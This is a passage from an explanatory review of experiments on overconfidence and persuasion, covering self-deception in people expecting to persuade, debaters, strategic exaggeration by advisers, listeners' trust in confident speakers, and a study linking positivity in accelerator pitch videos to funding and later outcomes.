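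This difference was only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if one person in the uninformed half who answered 5% is excluded. But in a second experiment with 400 people, the averages were 54.4% and 60.8%. Across all 688 people the effect was 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 62% of the others. It was stronger among people who thought that confidence persuades. Schwardmann and van der Weele found no sign that people were trying to feel less guilty about lying, or to enjoy the thought of having done well, the motive in Brunnermeier and Parker's model.

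Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a black or a red ball. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing black, and the others had a 25% chance. Some people got misleadingly good or bad news by luck, which changed their confidence but not their ability. Each contestant then met four employers in turn and told them, in one sentence, the probability that they were in the top two. The employers had a few seconds to look at each contestant and earned money for judging correctly.

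Each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The effect was still 0.29 points with the spoken number held constant, so employers were probably also responding to tone or expression. At that rate, the 4 to 6 points of confidence that people gained from expecting an interview would raise an employer's estimate by only 1 or 2 points.

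It is unclear whether a trained listener could resist this. In a third of the sessions, employers took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, and then seemed to respond to ability and ignore private confidence. But very few contestants in those sessions saw a misleading ball, so the data can't separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that when people could gather information about their own performance, they searched in ways that made flattering feedback more likely. This made them more confident, and the added confidence made them more persuasive.

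### Arguing an assigned side

Founders usually choose a project because they already believe in it, so their beliefs don't show how pitching affects a person. Debating tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The 19 motions included breaking up technology companies and funding geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to offset warming.

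Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning their side, and just before speaking they answered two kinds of question. The first asked for the probability of a factual statement that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. The second asked how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which does not depend on the debater's own skill.

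The two sides held the same factual beliefs before they knew the motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7.2 points on the facts and by 5.9 points on the other rooms. The average belief of the tournament judges, who had no side to argue, lay between the two. The average debater's factual beliefs had therefore moved by about half the gap, or 3 to 4 points.

Debaters were also paid for accuracy on these answers. Their chance of winning a prize was one minus the squared error, or Brier score. At the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly set the prize at €5 or €50. The larger prize did not narrow the gap on the facts. It may have helped a little on the other rooms, where the gap appeared to shrink from about 9 points to 5, but that difference was within the range of chance. Biased beliefs also cost the debaters little. Compared with the judges,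 they lost an average of about €0.19 when the prize was €5 and €2 when it was €50.

Hearing the other side did not help much either. After an hour of debate, debaters could name more arguments against their own position (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the two sides still differed by 5.1 points on the facts and 7.9 on the other rooms, and neither gap had changed by a statistically reliable amount. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap on the facts remained the next day. Among debaters with more than the median experience, the gap on the facts was less than half as large as among the rest, but the gap on the other rooms was just as large. The judges predicted the size of both gaps fairly well, so experienced debaters evidently know that this happens to people like them.

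Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on expected wins. Something similar could happen to a founder who spends a week preparing answers to sceptical investors.

The effect varied greatly between topics. On factual beliefs it was 0.58 standard deviations for geoengineering but only 0.05 for whether developing countries should put technologies such as 5G ahead of farming and manufacturing. The average across all motions was 0.26, smaller than in most earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because those studies used especially divisive topics or because journals publish large effects more readily.

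### Confidence as a tactic

Overconfidence can also be deliberate, and speakers sometimes gain by sounding less sure than they are. In *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) gave 15 intelligence-test puzzles to 464 people in Amsterdam, almost all undergraduates. They asked each person how likely they were to be in the top two of their group of four. In some versions, an opponent saw this estimate and then chose whether to compete with the person on their scores.

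In one version, the speaker earned €10 if the opponent stayed out. If the opponent competed, the higher scorer got €10 and the other got nothing, so the speaker wanted to look strong. In another version, the speaker earned €10 if the opponent stayed out but €15 or €25 if the opponent competed, and so wanted to look weak. Men gave an average of 65% when nobody would see the answer, 73% when they wanted to deter an opponent, and 53% when they wanted to attract one. Women did not reliably raise their answers to deter an opponent, but they lowered them from about 61% to 51% to attract one, a marginally significant drop.

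Participants also earned up to €10 for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, but the rule did little to discourage exaggeration. The expected loss from misreporting was €10 times the square of the exaggeration, so a man who believed 65% and said 73% gave up 10 × 0.08², or about 6 cents, in the hope of earning €10. Small penalties are ineffective in the theory of cheap talk for the same reason.

Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that this experiment can't separate what the speakers believed from what they claimed. Tactics alone also can't explain one result. In the version where speakers wanted to scare opponents off, the men deciding whether to compete gave an average of 76%, although no other player would see their answers. Charness and colleagues suggest that people carry a habit of sounding sure from familiar competitions into situations where it is useless, partly without noticing.

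Measuring the strategic part of overconfidence directly requires comparing what people claim in public with what they believe in private. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) did this in a series of online experiments. In the first, 216 people made ten forecasts of whether a stock would end above a given price. Some worked in private, while the others were advisers who told a client how confident they were and earned a ticket for a $50 prize draw each time the client chose to see their forecast.

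The client was a computer program that Van Zant had modelled on how earlier participants behaved. It rewarded confidence in the first round but penalised overconfidence after that. Each extra point of confidence in a wrong forecast reduced the adviser's odds of attracting the client in the next round by 5%, and extra confidence in a correct forecast did not improve those odds. Despite this incentive to tone down their claims, advisers were still more overconfident than the private group in the tenth round, by 0.35 standard deviations. The private group became less confident after a wrong forecast, while the advisers did not, although the evidence for this difference was weaker.

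A penalty could still work. The client's choices were partly random, and the advisers had only ten rounds to learn how it chose. Only 16 advisers received very strong signals that overconfidence was hurting them, too few to show whether such signals changed their behaviour. In the theory of cheap talk, the speaker knows the penalty in advance, but these advisers had to discover it, as does a founder whose investors stop returning calls without explanation.

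Van Zant's next experiments compared each person's public and private confidence about the same questions. In one, 362 people advised a client on five stocks and then judged the stocks again in private, with a prize for accuracy. When their message to the client was about their own ability to predict the price correctly, they claimed 0.35 standard deviations more confidence in public than in private. When the message gave only the chance that the price would end above or below a given level, the gap was small and statistically unreliable. Van Zant therefore recommends asking advisers how likely an event is rather than how sure they are of being right. An investor could ask, for example, for the chance that the device ships by June.

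Another experiment, with 220 people, tested whether advisers exaggerate to be helpful. When advisers could earn a reward for attracting the client, their public confidence was 0.49 standard deviations above their private confidence. Without the reward, it was slightly below, so helpfulness is unlikely to explain the exaggeration. In a further experiment, 360 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs and gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of. Only 61% of the ranges contained the true weight. People who earned more for appearing expert gave ranges 0.15 standard deviations narrower in public than in private.

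Van Zant also surveyed 94 professionals who give advice in fields such as law, finance and marketing. Each described one occasion when convincing someone of their expertise mattered for their job or income, and one when it did not. When it mattered, 37% admitted to showing more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when it did not.

Van Zant concludes that the exaggeration was deliberate and not self-deception, because people with a stronger reason to impress a client were no more confident afterwards in private. But everyone in these comparisons had already given advice, so any effect of advising on private belief would not have shown up. The samples were also too small to rule out an effect on private belief as large as the 0.31 standard deviations that Schwardmann and van der Weele found. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants met someone face to face, which is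 where self-deception is supposed to help, while Van Zant's advisers typed their messages.

### Bending the evidence towards a decision

People can also become overconfident when they have nobody to persuade. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, recruited 99 people at entrepreneurs' meetings in South Korea and the United States, almost all of whom had started a business. Each decided whether to pursue a hypothetical venture, either a laundry additive or a coating for wooden furniture. They read an introduction and then four pages on distribution, market size, production and promotion. Boyle and colleagues had written this material and tested it in advance so that it favoured neither accepting nor rejecting the venture.

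After each page, the entrepreneurs rated how attractive the new information made the venture, from 1 to 9, and estimated the chance that they would commit to it. A neutral page should get a 5, so Boyle and colleagues counted 2 points of distortion if someone leaning towards accepting gave it a 7 or someone leaning towards rejecting gave it a 3. The average distortion was 1.43 points out of a possible 4.

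An early preference leads people to read the next page as favouring it, which strengthens the preference and makes the following page look more favourable still. Among the 68 entrepreneurs in the analysis, average confidence in the leading option rose from 31 to 53 on a 100-point scale, although the new pages contained no net evidence for or against it. Those who distorted the information more gained more confidence, and the entrepreneurs' impressions of their own bias were unrelated to their actual bias.

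The loop also occurred in people who turned the venture down. Among people whose final decisions were clear, the 29 who accepted went from 41 to 84 and the 15 who rejected went from 38 to 80. A critic reading ambiguous test results may therefore become too sure of failure, just as a founder becomes too sure of success. But nearly all the accepters had favoured the venture from the start, while many of the rejecters changed their minds along the way.

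The data are messy, however. Boyle and colleagues excluded 31 of the 99 people, including 12 who were already completely certain after reading only the introduction. Of the remaining 68, 20 made a final decision that did not match the preference they had just given. The study had no comparison group that saw all the information at once, though earlier research suggests that seeing it this way reduces distortion. The link between distortion and confidence is also only a correlation. Another study, in which groups of four business students had to agree on a choice, found almost no distortion as long as some members still preferred different options.

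### Why detecting lies is not enough

In these experiments, Van Zant's advisers claimed more than they privately believed, while the Munich contestants, the debaters and the entrepreneurs privately became surer than their evidence justified. A single pitch could easily contain both kinds of overclaiming.

Sincere overconfidence can be larger than deliberate exaggeration. Van Zant's stock forecasters averaged 76% confidence when they judged the same stocks both in public and in private, but they were right only 54% of the time. Most of that gap remained when nobody else would see their answers and they could win a prize for accuracy. Even if an investor had corrected for every deliberate exaggeration, the forecasts would still have been much too confident.

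When founders invest their own money in their companies, it is evidence that they are sincere, but not that their claims are accurate. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research finding that, in the years before the 2007–8 financial crisis, people who worked in mortgage sales did worse with their own property investments than people outside the business. They also cite research finding that financial advisers personally buy the same underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. They speculate that self-persuasion played a part in the rise and fall of the blood-testing company Theranos. None of these cases had random assignment, so other explanations are possible. For example, people who already believed house prices would rise may have been more likely to go into mortgage sales.

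A penalty for missed forecasts also does little to restrain a founder who believes his own forecast, because he expects to meet it. To change his mind, someone has to give him information he hasn't already distorted, such as the success rate of similar projects or the results of a test he did not design.

People in these experiments judged their own test scores, stock prices, strangers' weights, debating motions and invented ventures, but not whether a new technology would work. Most did so within an hour or two and for prizes of €50 or less. A founder may repeat the same pitch for years, which could strengthen the effect, and have a fortune at stake, which could weaken it. Random assignment makes the experiments convincing, but it also removes the selection that brings unusually optimistic people into a business.

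The effects are also too small to explain a founder who claims 90% when the true chance is 20%. Expecting to persuade someone raised private confidence by 4 to 6 points, and men exaggerated by about 8 points to scare off a rival. The laboratory tasks may have left less room for exaggeration, because everyone knew that a test score or a stock price would soon show who was right. Often no one can check a founder's claim for years, and in the meantime much of the evidence is as ambiguous as the pages Boyle and colleagues wrote.

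## Experiments on how listeners respond to confidence

Speakers exaggerate largely because they expect listeners to reward it. Psychologists have tested whether listeners do, usually by giving them advice from people who know the same amount but differ in how sure they sound. Listeners tend to follow the surer adviser, but this preference shrinks or reverses when they can see how often the adviser was right.

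### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the listener's habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, each of whom gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, and the other favoured the same direction on every stock with more confidence. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports that the gap was 15 percentage points, so when the first adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the second gave it 80%. Both favoured the right direction on 18 of the 24 stocks.

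Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. They also thought he knew more. In the third of Price and Stone's experiments, his confidence made students wrongly think he had been right more often.

The students may have compared the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose one adviser always gives 75% to the direction he favours and the other always gives 90%, and both are right on 18 stocks out of 24. The surer adviser is closer to the truth on those 18 but much further from it on the other six, so his Brier score is worse, at 0.21 against 0.19. Students who counted how often each adviser came closer would prefer the overconfident one, and they would have to average the squared errors to see that he was worse.

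Listeners can reasonably use confidence as a clue to knowledge if speakers are calibrated, because an adviser who says 80% then knows more about the stocks than one who says 65%. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond to confidence when speakers have no reason to mislead them. They asked 56 students, in pairs, to match a police composite picture of a suspect to one of nine photographs. On most trials, one partner had a good likeness and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's picture. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face and nothing if they disagreed.

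After up to two minutes of conversation, the partner with the good likeness persuaded the other on 61% of these trials, and the partner with the poor likeness did so on 32%. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a poor likeness picked the right face only 7% of the time, but people with a poor likeness and a better-informed partner picked it 60% of the time. In a second experiment, 82 students did an easier task, comparing the sizes of simple shapes. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. Better-informed partners also felt more confident, at about 84 on a 100-point scale compared with 68 for the others.

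In a third experiment, the effect was about as strong when pairs typed messages as when they talked face to face, so written words alone can evidently convey confidence well enough to persuade.

Both partners in these pairs wanted the same decision, which is the condition under which cheap talk can be informative in Farrell and Rabin's theory. Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to such cases. They expect a customer to be unmoved by a used-car dealer who says confidently that a car will last five more years, though they didn't test this. A founder's interests fall somewhere between the partner's and the dealer's. The founder and the investor both want the product to work, but the founder wants the investor's money even if it probably won't.

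Confidence can also help speakers when listeners have no record to check and no shared reward. A 2010 study by Karmarkar and Tormala suggested that experts persuade better when they sound unsure. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (2024), Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Sounding certain helped experts by 0.28 standard deviations. The gain for non-experts was 0.10, which was within the range of chance, and the effect across both groups was 0.18. This supports the heuristic but suggests that it is weak when the listener has little at stake.

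### When listeners can see the record

According to the calibration hypothesis, people trust a speaker whose confidence matches her accuracy, and a confident speaker loses more credibility than a cautious one when proved wrong. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, describe earlier experiments that support it. Witnesses who had been confident but wrong about one memory became less believable when they testified confidently about others. In another study, people preferred a boastful job applicant to more modest ones until they learned that he had exaggerated a crucial skill, and then passed him over even though he was as skilled as the rest.

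Researchers in this debate usually call a speaker well calibrated if she is confident when right and unsure when wrong. This is closer to what forecasters call discrimination, because it doesn't require her 80% claims to come true 80% of the time.

Sah and colleagues tested both hypotheses with the same task. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, participants got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the person's whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and his confidence that it included the true weight. Confident advisers gave an average confidence of 95%, and cautious ones 30%. In each group, half of the advisers were right about all of the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight each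 time, and more accurate guesses improved their chance of winning a $100 prize.

Participants then rated their advisers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as competence and reliability. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones scored 4.00 and the cautious ones 3.67. Among inaccurate advisers, the confident ones scored 2.23 and the cautious ones 2.84. Confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts.

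Sah and colleagues also measured influence, meaning how far people moved from their own guess towards the adviser's. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and changes her guess to 160 has moved 50% of the way. On five more photographs, for which the advisers didn't say how confident they were, people moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been accurate and 54% towards those who hadn't. The advisers' earlier confidence made no reliable difference.

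In a second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could check the adviser's accuracy. Some learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been. Others could buy this information for one lottery ticket, when they could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The rest never learned it. The table gives the share of the distance that people moved towards the advice.

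| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | Yes |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |

People who got no feedback trusted and followed confident advisers more, whether or not the advisers were right. People who got free feedback gave the lowest ratings to confident advisers who were wrong again.

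People who could buy feedback did so only 22% of the time. About 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers' advice and 42% of the way towards cautious advisers' advice. Buyers moved about the same distance towards both, but they chose to check and may have been more careful to begin with.

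When feedback was for sale, confidence increased the advisers' influence but did not reliably raise their ratings. An investor may sincerely believe that a confident manner doesn't sway her and still be influenced by it.

Price and Stone's students had also seen the outcomes, and most still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had no money at stake and may not have paid attention. The difference between the advisers was also much smaller, at 15 points instead of 65. Overconfidence is easy to notice in an adviser who says 95% and is wrong five times running, but much harder to notice in one who says 90% and is right 75% of the time, and 24 outcomes are too few to show the difference clearly. A founder who exaggerates moderately may therefore still benefit from sounding confident, even with an investor who keeps track of outcomes.

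### Confidence shown by manner

Some overconfident people keep their status even after others learn how they performed. Earlier research had found that confident people gained status in groups whether or not their ability justified it, but other group members were unlikely to find out how able they were. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) examined what happens when they do. In its three studies, as Tenney and colleagues summarise them, confident people had higher status at first. After the others received clear information about actual performance, the overconfident people still had no lower status than people who had judged their own ability accurately. This result can't rule out a small penalty, but it does not fit the experiments with witnesses and job applicants.

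Tenney and colleagues noticed that the two sets of studies dealt with different kinds of confidence. The witnesses and applicants had stated their confidence in words, while people in Kennedy, Anderson and Moore's studies mostly showed it through tone of voice and posture. Nobody can tell whether a loud voice means 60% or 95% confidence, or exactly which claim it refers to, so the speaker can later deny having been so sure.

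To test this explanation, Tenney and colleagues ran five experiments in which people compared a confident candidate with a cautious one as a possible collaborator or adviser. Some confident candidates expressed their confidence in words and others through their manner. At first, people preferred both kinds of confident candidate to the cautious one. After learning that the candidates had performed poorly, they rated the confident candidate below the cautious one if he had expressed his confidence in words, but still above the cautious one if he had shown it through his manner.

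Tenney and colleagues tested whether a confident manner is so attractive that people forgive anything. When they tied the manner clearly to a claim that could prove false, it hurt the candidate. Other candidates with a confident manner seem to have been protected because they could deny the claim. Tenney and colleagues note that someone who nods enthusiastically in answer to a pointed question, for example, could hardly deny later that he had meant yes.

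A founder who answers every question quickly and without hesitation can seem sure of success without saying anything that might later prove false. Moore and Bazerman describe political candidates who do the same. An investor can get a checkable claim by asking for the probability of success by a specific date and writing down the answer.

### Confident speakers and certain forecasts

A founder who honestly puts the chance of shipping by June 2029 at 60% could tell an investor either of these:

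- "I'm not sure, but I'd guess there's a 60% chance that we ship by June 2029."
- "We've timed every remaining step, and there's a 60% chance that we ship by June 2029."

Both versions give the same forecast. In the first, the founder doubts her own judgment. In the second, she trusts her judgment and is uncertain only about the event. "We will ship by June 2029" would be a certain forecast, and it would be false.

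Listeners react mostly to a speaker's self-doubt. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after hearing advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between a certain and an uncertain adviser, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. The founder's second wording should therefore hurt her little or not at all with such listeners compared with "We will ship by June 2029", while the first might hurt her somewhat.

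This distinction also helps explain the weight-guessing results. Sah and colleagues' cautious adviser said he was "30% confident" in his answer, which a listener could easily take as self-doubt. Van Zant found a similar difference in speakers, with advisers exaggerating more about their own skill than about the stock price.

Price and Stone's result fits less well, because both of their advisers gave the chance that a stock would rise and students preferred the higher number. People may not mind being given a probability but still think that someone who says 80% knows more than someone who says 65%. If so, a founder who gives an honest 60% could still lose to a rival who exaggerates to 90%.

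*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* finds that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seems to allow near-certainty. It also finds that advisers can look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one prediction to the next. For example, a founder might give a 90% chance of a working prototype, 60% of regulatory approval and 30% of a profitable factory. Such variation can be evidence that the founder can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, though the founder could also make the numbers up.

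Stressing one's certainty may not make a claim more convincing. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) ran nine studies with 2,784 people and found that "I am certain" was often less credible than a plain statement of the same thing. In one study, one man in a pub said that a town was 50 miles away, and another said he was certain that a different town was 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought the first man was more confident. People seem to take a claim of certainty as a sign that somebody disagrees or that the speaker is relying on judgment instead of facts. Founders often say simply that something "will" happen, and this can therefore sound more confident than saying they are certain of it.

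### Ranges and persuasion

A person might rate an uncertain adviser highly but still ignore the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, tested whether people follow uncertain advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made their own predictions, mostly about American sports, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. In most studies, they chose whether their own prediction or the advice would determine their bonus. One group saw a single best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. The other group saw the same guess with a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

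In the ten sports studies, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to follow advice when it came with a range. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically reliable in seven. In the study with the largest sample outside sports, people predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August 2020. They moved 52% of the way towards a model's forecast when it came with a range and 48% when it did not. A study about strangers' preferences, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, compared 75% and 95% ranges. Both raised the share of advice that people followed from about 35% to 41%, so listeners hardly reacted to how much uncertainty the adviser admitted.

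Part of the explanation is that a range shows people when their own guess is implausible. Most of the effect came from people whose guesses fell outside the range. In the study of preferences, a 75% range raised the share of advice that these people followed from 37% to 45%. People whose guesses fell inside the range followed the advice no more than before, and in the COVID-19 study they followed it less. For example, if a founder gives an 80% chance of a launch between 2028 and 2030, an investor who expected 2032 can see that her guess is well outside what he considers likely, and she may move towards his dates. An investor who already expected 2029 might be reassured and keep her estimate.

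Adding a range can make a forecast more persuasive even when the forecast is worthless. In one study, Gaertig and Simmons drew an adviser's predictions of baseball hits at random. Participants would have done better with their own guesses, but they still chose the random advice 35% of the time when it came with a range and 31% when it did not. In another study, a range made good and random advice more persuasive by about the same amount. A range seems to persuade because it suggests that the speaker has thought about uncertainty, and a founder can offer one without having done so. An investor can, however, later check the range against the outcome.

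### Claims that nobody can check for years

An investor who hears a pitch is in much the same position as the people in Sah and colleagues' experiment who got no feedback. The product will succeed or fail years after she has paid, and a first-time founder may have no record of dated claims. If he has one, she would have to search old presentations and call former customers to find it. Sah and colleagues note that the forecasts of politicians and consultants are similarly hard to check because they are vague, depend on many conditions and take a long time to come true. If investors behave like the weight guessers, they will follow confident founders more and check them less.

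Professional investors may behave differently. Most of the people in these experiments were students or Americans recruited online, playing for a few dollars or a chance at $100. Investors have far more to lose, which should make them check more, but many also hear more pitches than they could investigate. They also know that the founder gains if they believe him, whereas most of the advisers in the experiments had no obvious reason to exaggerate. An experiment that showed MBA students a pitch came closer to the real situation.

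Founders also influence the outcomes they predict. Gaertig and Simmons's advisers predicted baseball games and pandemic deaths, which no one would have expected them to control. An investor who hears a founder give a 60% forecast might wonder whether the founder is committed to the project. Honest probabilities could therefore hurt founders more than the experiments suggest. Gaertig and Simmons also expect people to tolerate uncertainty less in some fields, such as medicine.

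The delay also weakens the penalty that the calibration hypothesis predicts. In the earlier cheap-talk example, the founder gained 1 from funding and lost 1.25 from a miss, so those with the worst prospects stayed quiet. Suppose half of all failed claims never hurt the founder, because he gave no date, or conveyed his certainty only by his manner, or the people who heard him have moved on. His expected loss from a miss is then 0.625, less than the 1 he gains from funding. Every founder is better off claiming 90%, so the investor again learns nothing from the claim.

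An investor can get some of the evidence sooner by asking for predictions that can be checked within months. If a founder makes five independent claims at 95% confidence about what the prototype will do by certain dates, and he is calibrated, he has about a 2% chance of getting two or more wrong. If his 95% claims come true only 60% of the time, the chance is 66%. Five claims were also enough for participants in Sah and colleagues' study to turn against confident advisers, although those advisers got everything wrong. A founder who meets his prototype dates could still be far too sure about the market in 2030, because the two kinds of prediction may require different knowledge.

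## Evidence from real investment pitches

In most laboratory experiments, listeners risked little and heard fictional advisers. Studies of founders asking for real money rarely cover how likely the founders said they were to succeed. They instead measure enthusiasm, warmth, humility or narcissism, which software or trained observers can score in any pitch.

None of these is a stated probability. A founder can say excitedly that her chance of success is 60%, or mumble that the product will definitely work. The studies show which manner attracts money, and one also shows how the companies later fared, but they provide only indirect evidence about near-certain claims.

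### A thousand application videos

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, analysed 1,139 videos that founders made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. Accelerators give young companies a small investment and some help. These five offered standard amounts between $20,000 and $150,000, so their main decision was whether to invest. The median video lasted 68 seconds. The accelerators funded 97 of the applicants, or 8.5%, and more than half of those were at MassChallenge. Because MassChallenge accepted a third of its applicants in the sample and Y Combinator accepted 5%, Hu and Ma adjusted for differences between accelerators.

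Hu and Ma measured each pitch with off-the-shelf software. One program processed ten frames per second and estimated the probability that each face showed happiness, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. Another transcribed the speech, and they counted the positive, negative, warm and ability-related words. Other programs scored how pleasant and how excited the voices sounded.

Hu and Ma combined these measures into one number, the pitch factor, using factor analysis, a method that finds the weighted mix of measures that captures as much as possible of the variation between videos. The pitch factor, which they describe as overall positivity, mostly reflects the voice. Its loadings, which show how closely it follows each measure, were 0.91 for vocal excitement and 0.88 for vocal pleasantness, but only 0.08 for happy faces and 0.06 for warm words. When human raters judged which of two videos was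 more positive, they agreed with the software about 89% of the time.

Teams whose pitch factor was one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to get funding, a difference equal to 35% of the average funding rate of 8.5%. Accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. If positivity caused that whole difference, a highly positive pitch would win funding for about 7 of every 100 teams that would not get it with a flat pitch.

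In UBC Sauder's *Pitch perfect* (2025), Hu says that smiling for ten more seconds in a 60-second video is associated with about a 15% increase in the chance of funding. That increase is relative to a small baseline chance, so it amounts to a little over one percentage point.

An increase of one standard deviation in warm language also went with a 2.9-point higher chance of funding, while the same increase in words about ability went with a 4.5-point lower chance. Pitches that mentioned cash flow did about 5 points better than others, and those that talked more about the past did slightly better. Talking about the future brought no reliable gain. The result for ability words suggests that founders can't raise money simply by asserting their competence, but word counts don't separate boasts from dull descriptions of an efficient process.

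Investors also seem to have given more weight to women's delivery than to men's. A one-standard-deviation increase in positivity was associated with a chance of funding that was 1.6 percentage points higher for all-male teams and 21.8 points higher for all-female teams. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the figure for women falls to 7.4 points when Hu and Ma put both groups in one model, and the difference then narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In mixed teams, funding was associated with the men's delivery but not the women's, though that difference could be due to chance.

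### Do better founders just give better pitches?

Founders with better companies may have more reason to sound excited, so Hu and Ma added the founders' education, work history and earlier startups to an analysis that already adjusted for what the pitch was about. The effect of positivity fell only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.4 points.

They also estimated how much the facts they couldn't measure might matter, using a formula from the economist Emily Oster:

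$$\beta_{\text{adj}} \approx \beta_c - \delta\,\frac{(\beta_u-\beta_c)(R^2_{\max}-R^2_c)}{R^2_c-R^2_u}$$

Here *β*ᵤ and *β*𝒸 are the effects of positivity on funding before and after adding the information about founders, and the matching *R*² values are the shares of the variation in funding that each model explains. *R*²ₘₐₓ is the share that a model with every relevant fact would explain. *δ* is how strongly the unmeasured facts are related to positivity, compared with the measured ones. If the measured facts explain a lot of the variation in funding but hardly change the effect of positivity, the unmeasured facts would have to be much more strongly related to positivity than the measured ones to remove the effect.

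The effect was 2.3 points in the version of the model that the formula requires. It fell to 1.9 points when Hu and Ma assumed that the unmeasured facts mattered twice as much as the measured ones, and to 0.6 points when they also assumed that a complete model would explain every funding decision.

The result is fairly robust, but *δ* is still a guess. Hu and Ma found LinkedIn profiles for the founders of only 693 of the 1,139 startups. The accelerators also saw the rest of each application. A working prototype or a first big customer described there could have both made the founder cheerful and persuaded the investors.

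The sample could also be biased, because Hu and Ma collected the videos from public websites and founders can delete them. They followed 527 recent videos and found that 126 had disappeared by March 2020. The missing videos were no more or less positive than the rest, and their founders were about as likely to have received funding. The results were similar at a university's startup programme, where they had every submitted application.

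### What happened to the funded companies

Hu and Ma followed the startups until 2023 to see whether founders' enthusiasm, which investors favoured, was a sign of a good company. Among the 270 startups that had received early funding, either from the accelerator or from another investor, one standard deviation more positivity was associated with a 3.3-point lower chance of later raising venture capital, which 40% of them did. It was also associated with a 3.8-point lower chance of a stock market listing or a sale, which 9% achieved, though that estimate depends on only about two dozen companies. The more positive startups also had fewer employees and updated their websites less often.

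Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders, but they don't conclude that enthusiasm harms a company. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 40% among enthusiastic teams, and likewise among reserved teams. An investor funds every team that she thinks has a chance above 30%, but she overrates the enthusiastic ones by 10 percentage points, so she funds them whenever their true chance is above 20%.

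| Teams | Share funded | Success rate if funded | Success rate if not funded | Success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Reserved | 25% | 35% | 15% | 20% |

In this example, enthusiasm is unrelated to success, but enthusiastic teams get funded twice as often and then do worse. Among unfunded teams, the enthusiastic ones do worse too, because the investor rejects only the weakest of them. Hu and Ma also found that more positive startups did worse in their full sample of 1,139, but that analysis adjusted for whether a startup had received early funding. As the table shows, a lower funding bar for enthusiastic founders could produce this result even if they ran equally good companies. Hu calls the underperformance a "selection problem" and says that positive teams with great ideas almost always do very well.

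The same pattern could arise without any bias. Suppose the investor judges everyone correctly, and the enthusiastic teams' chances are spread evenly from 20% to 34%. She funds 29% of them, and 32% of those succeed. She funds 25% of the reserved teams, and 35% of those succeed. The enthusiastic teams again get funded more often but succeed less often once funded, because few of them are outstanding. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on assumptions about how the two groups' prospects are distributed.

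Research on hiring is consistent with Hu and Ma's interpretation, though. They cite work by Kaplan and Sorensen, who found that boards are more likely to hire chief executives with strong interpersonal skills, and that in venture-backed companies these skills are associated with worse later performance.

### What the business students believed

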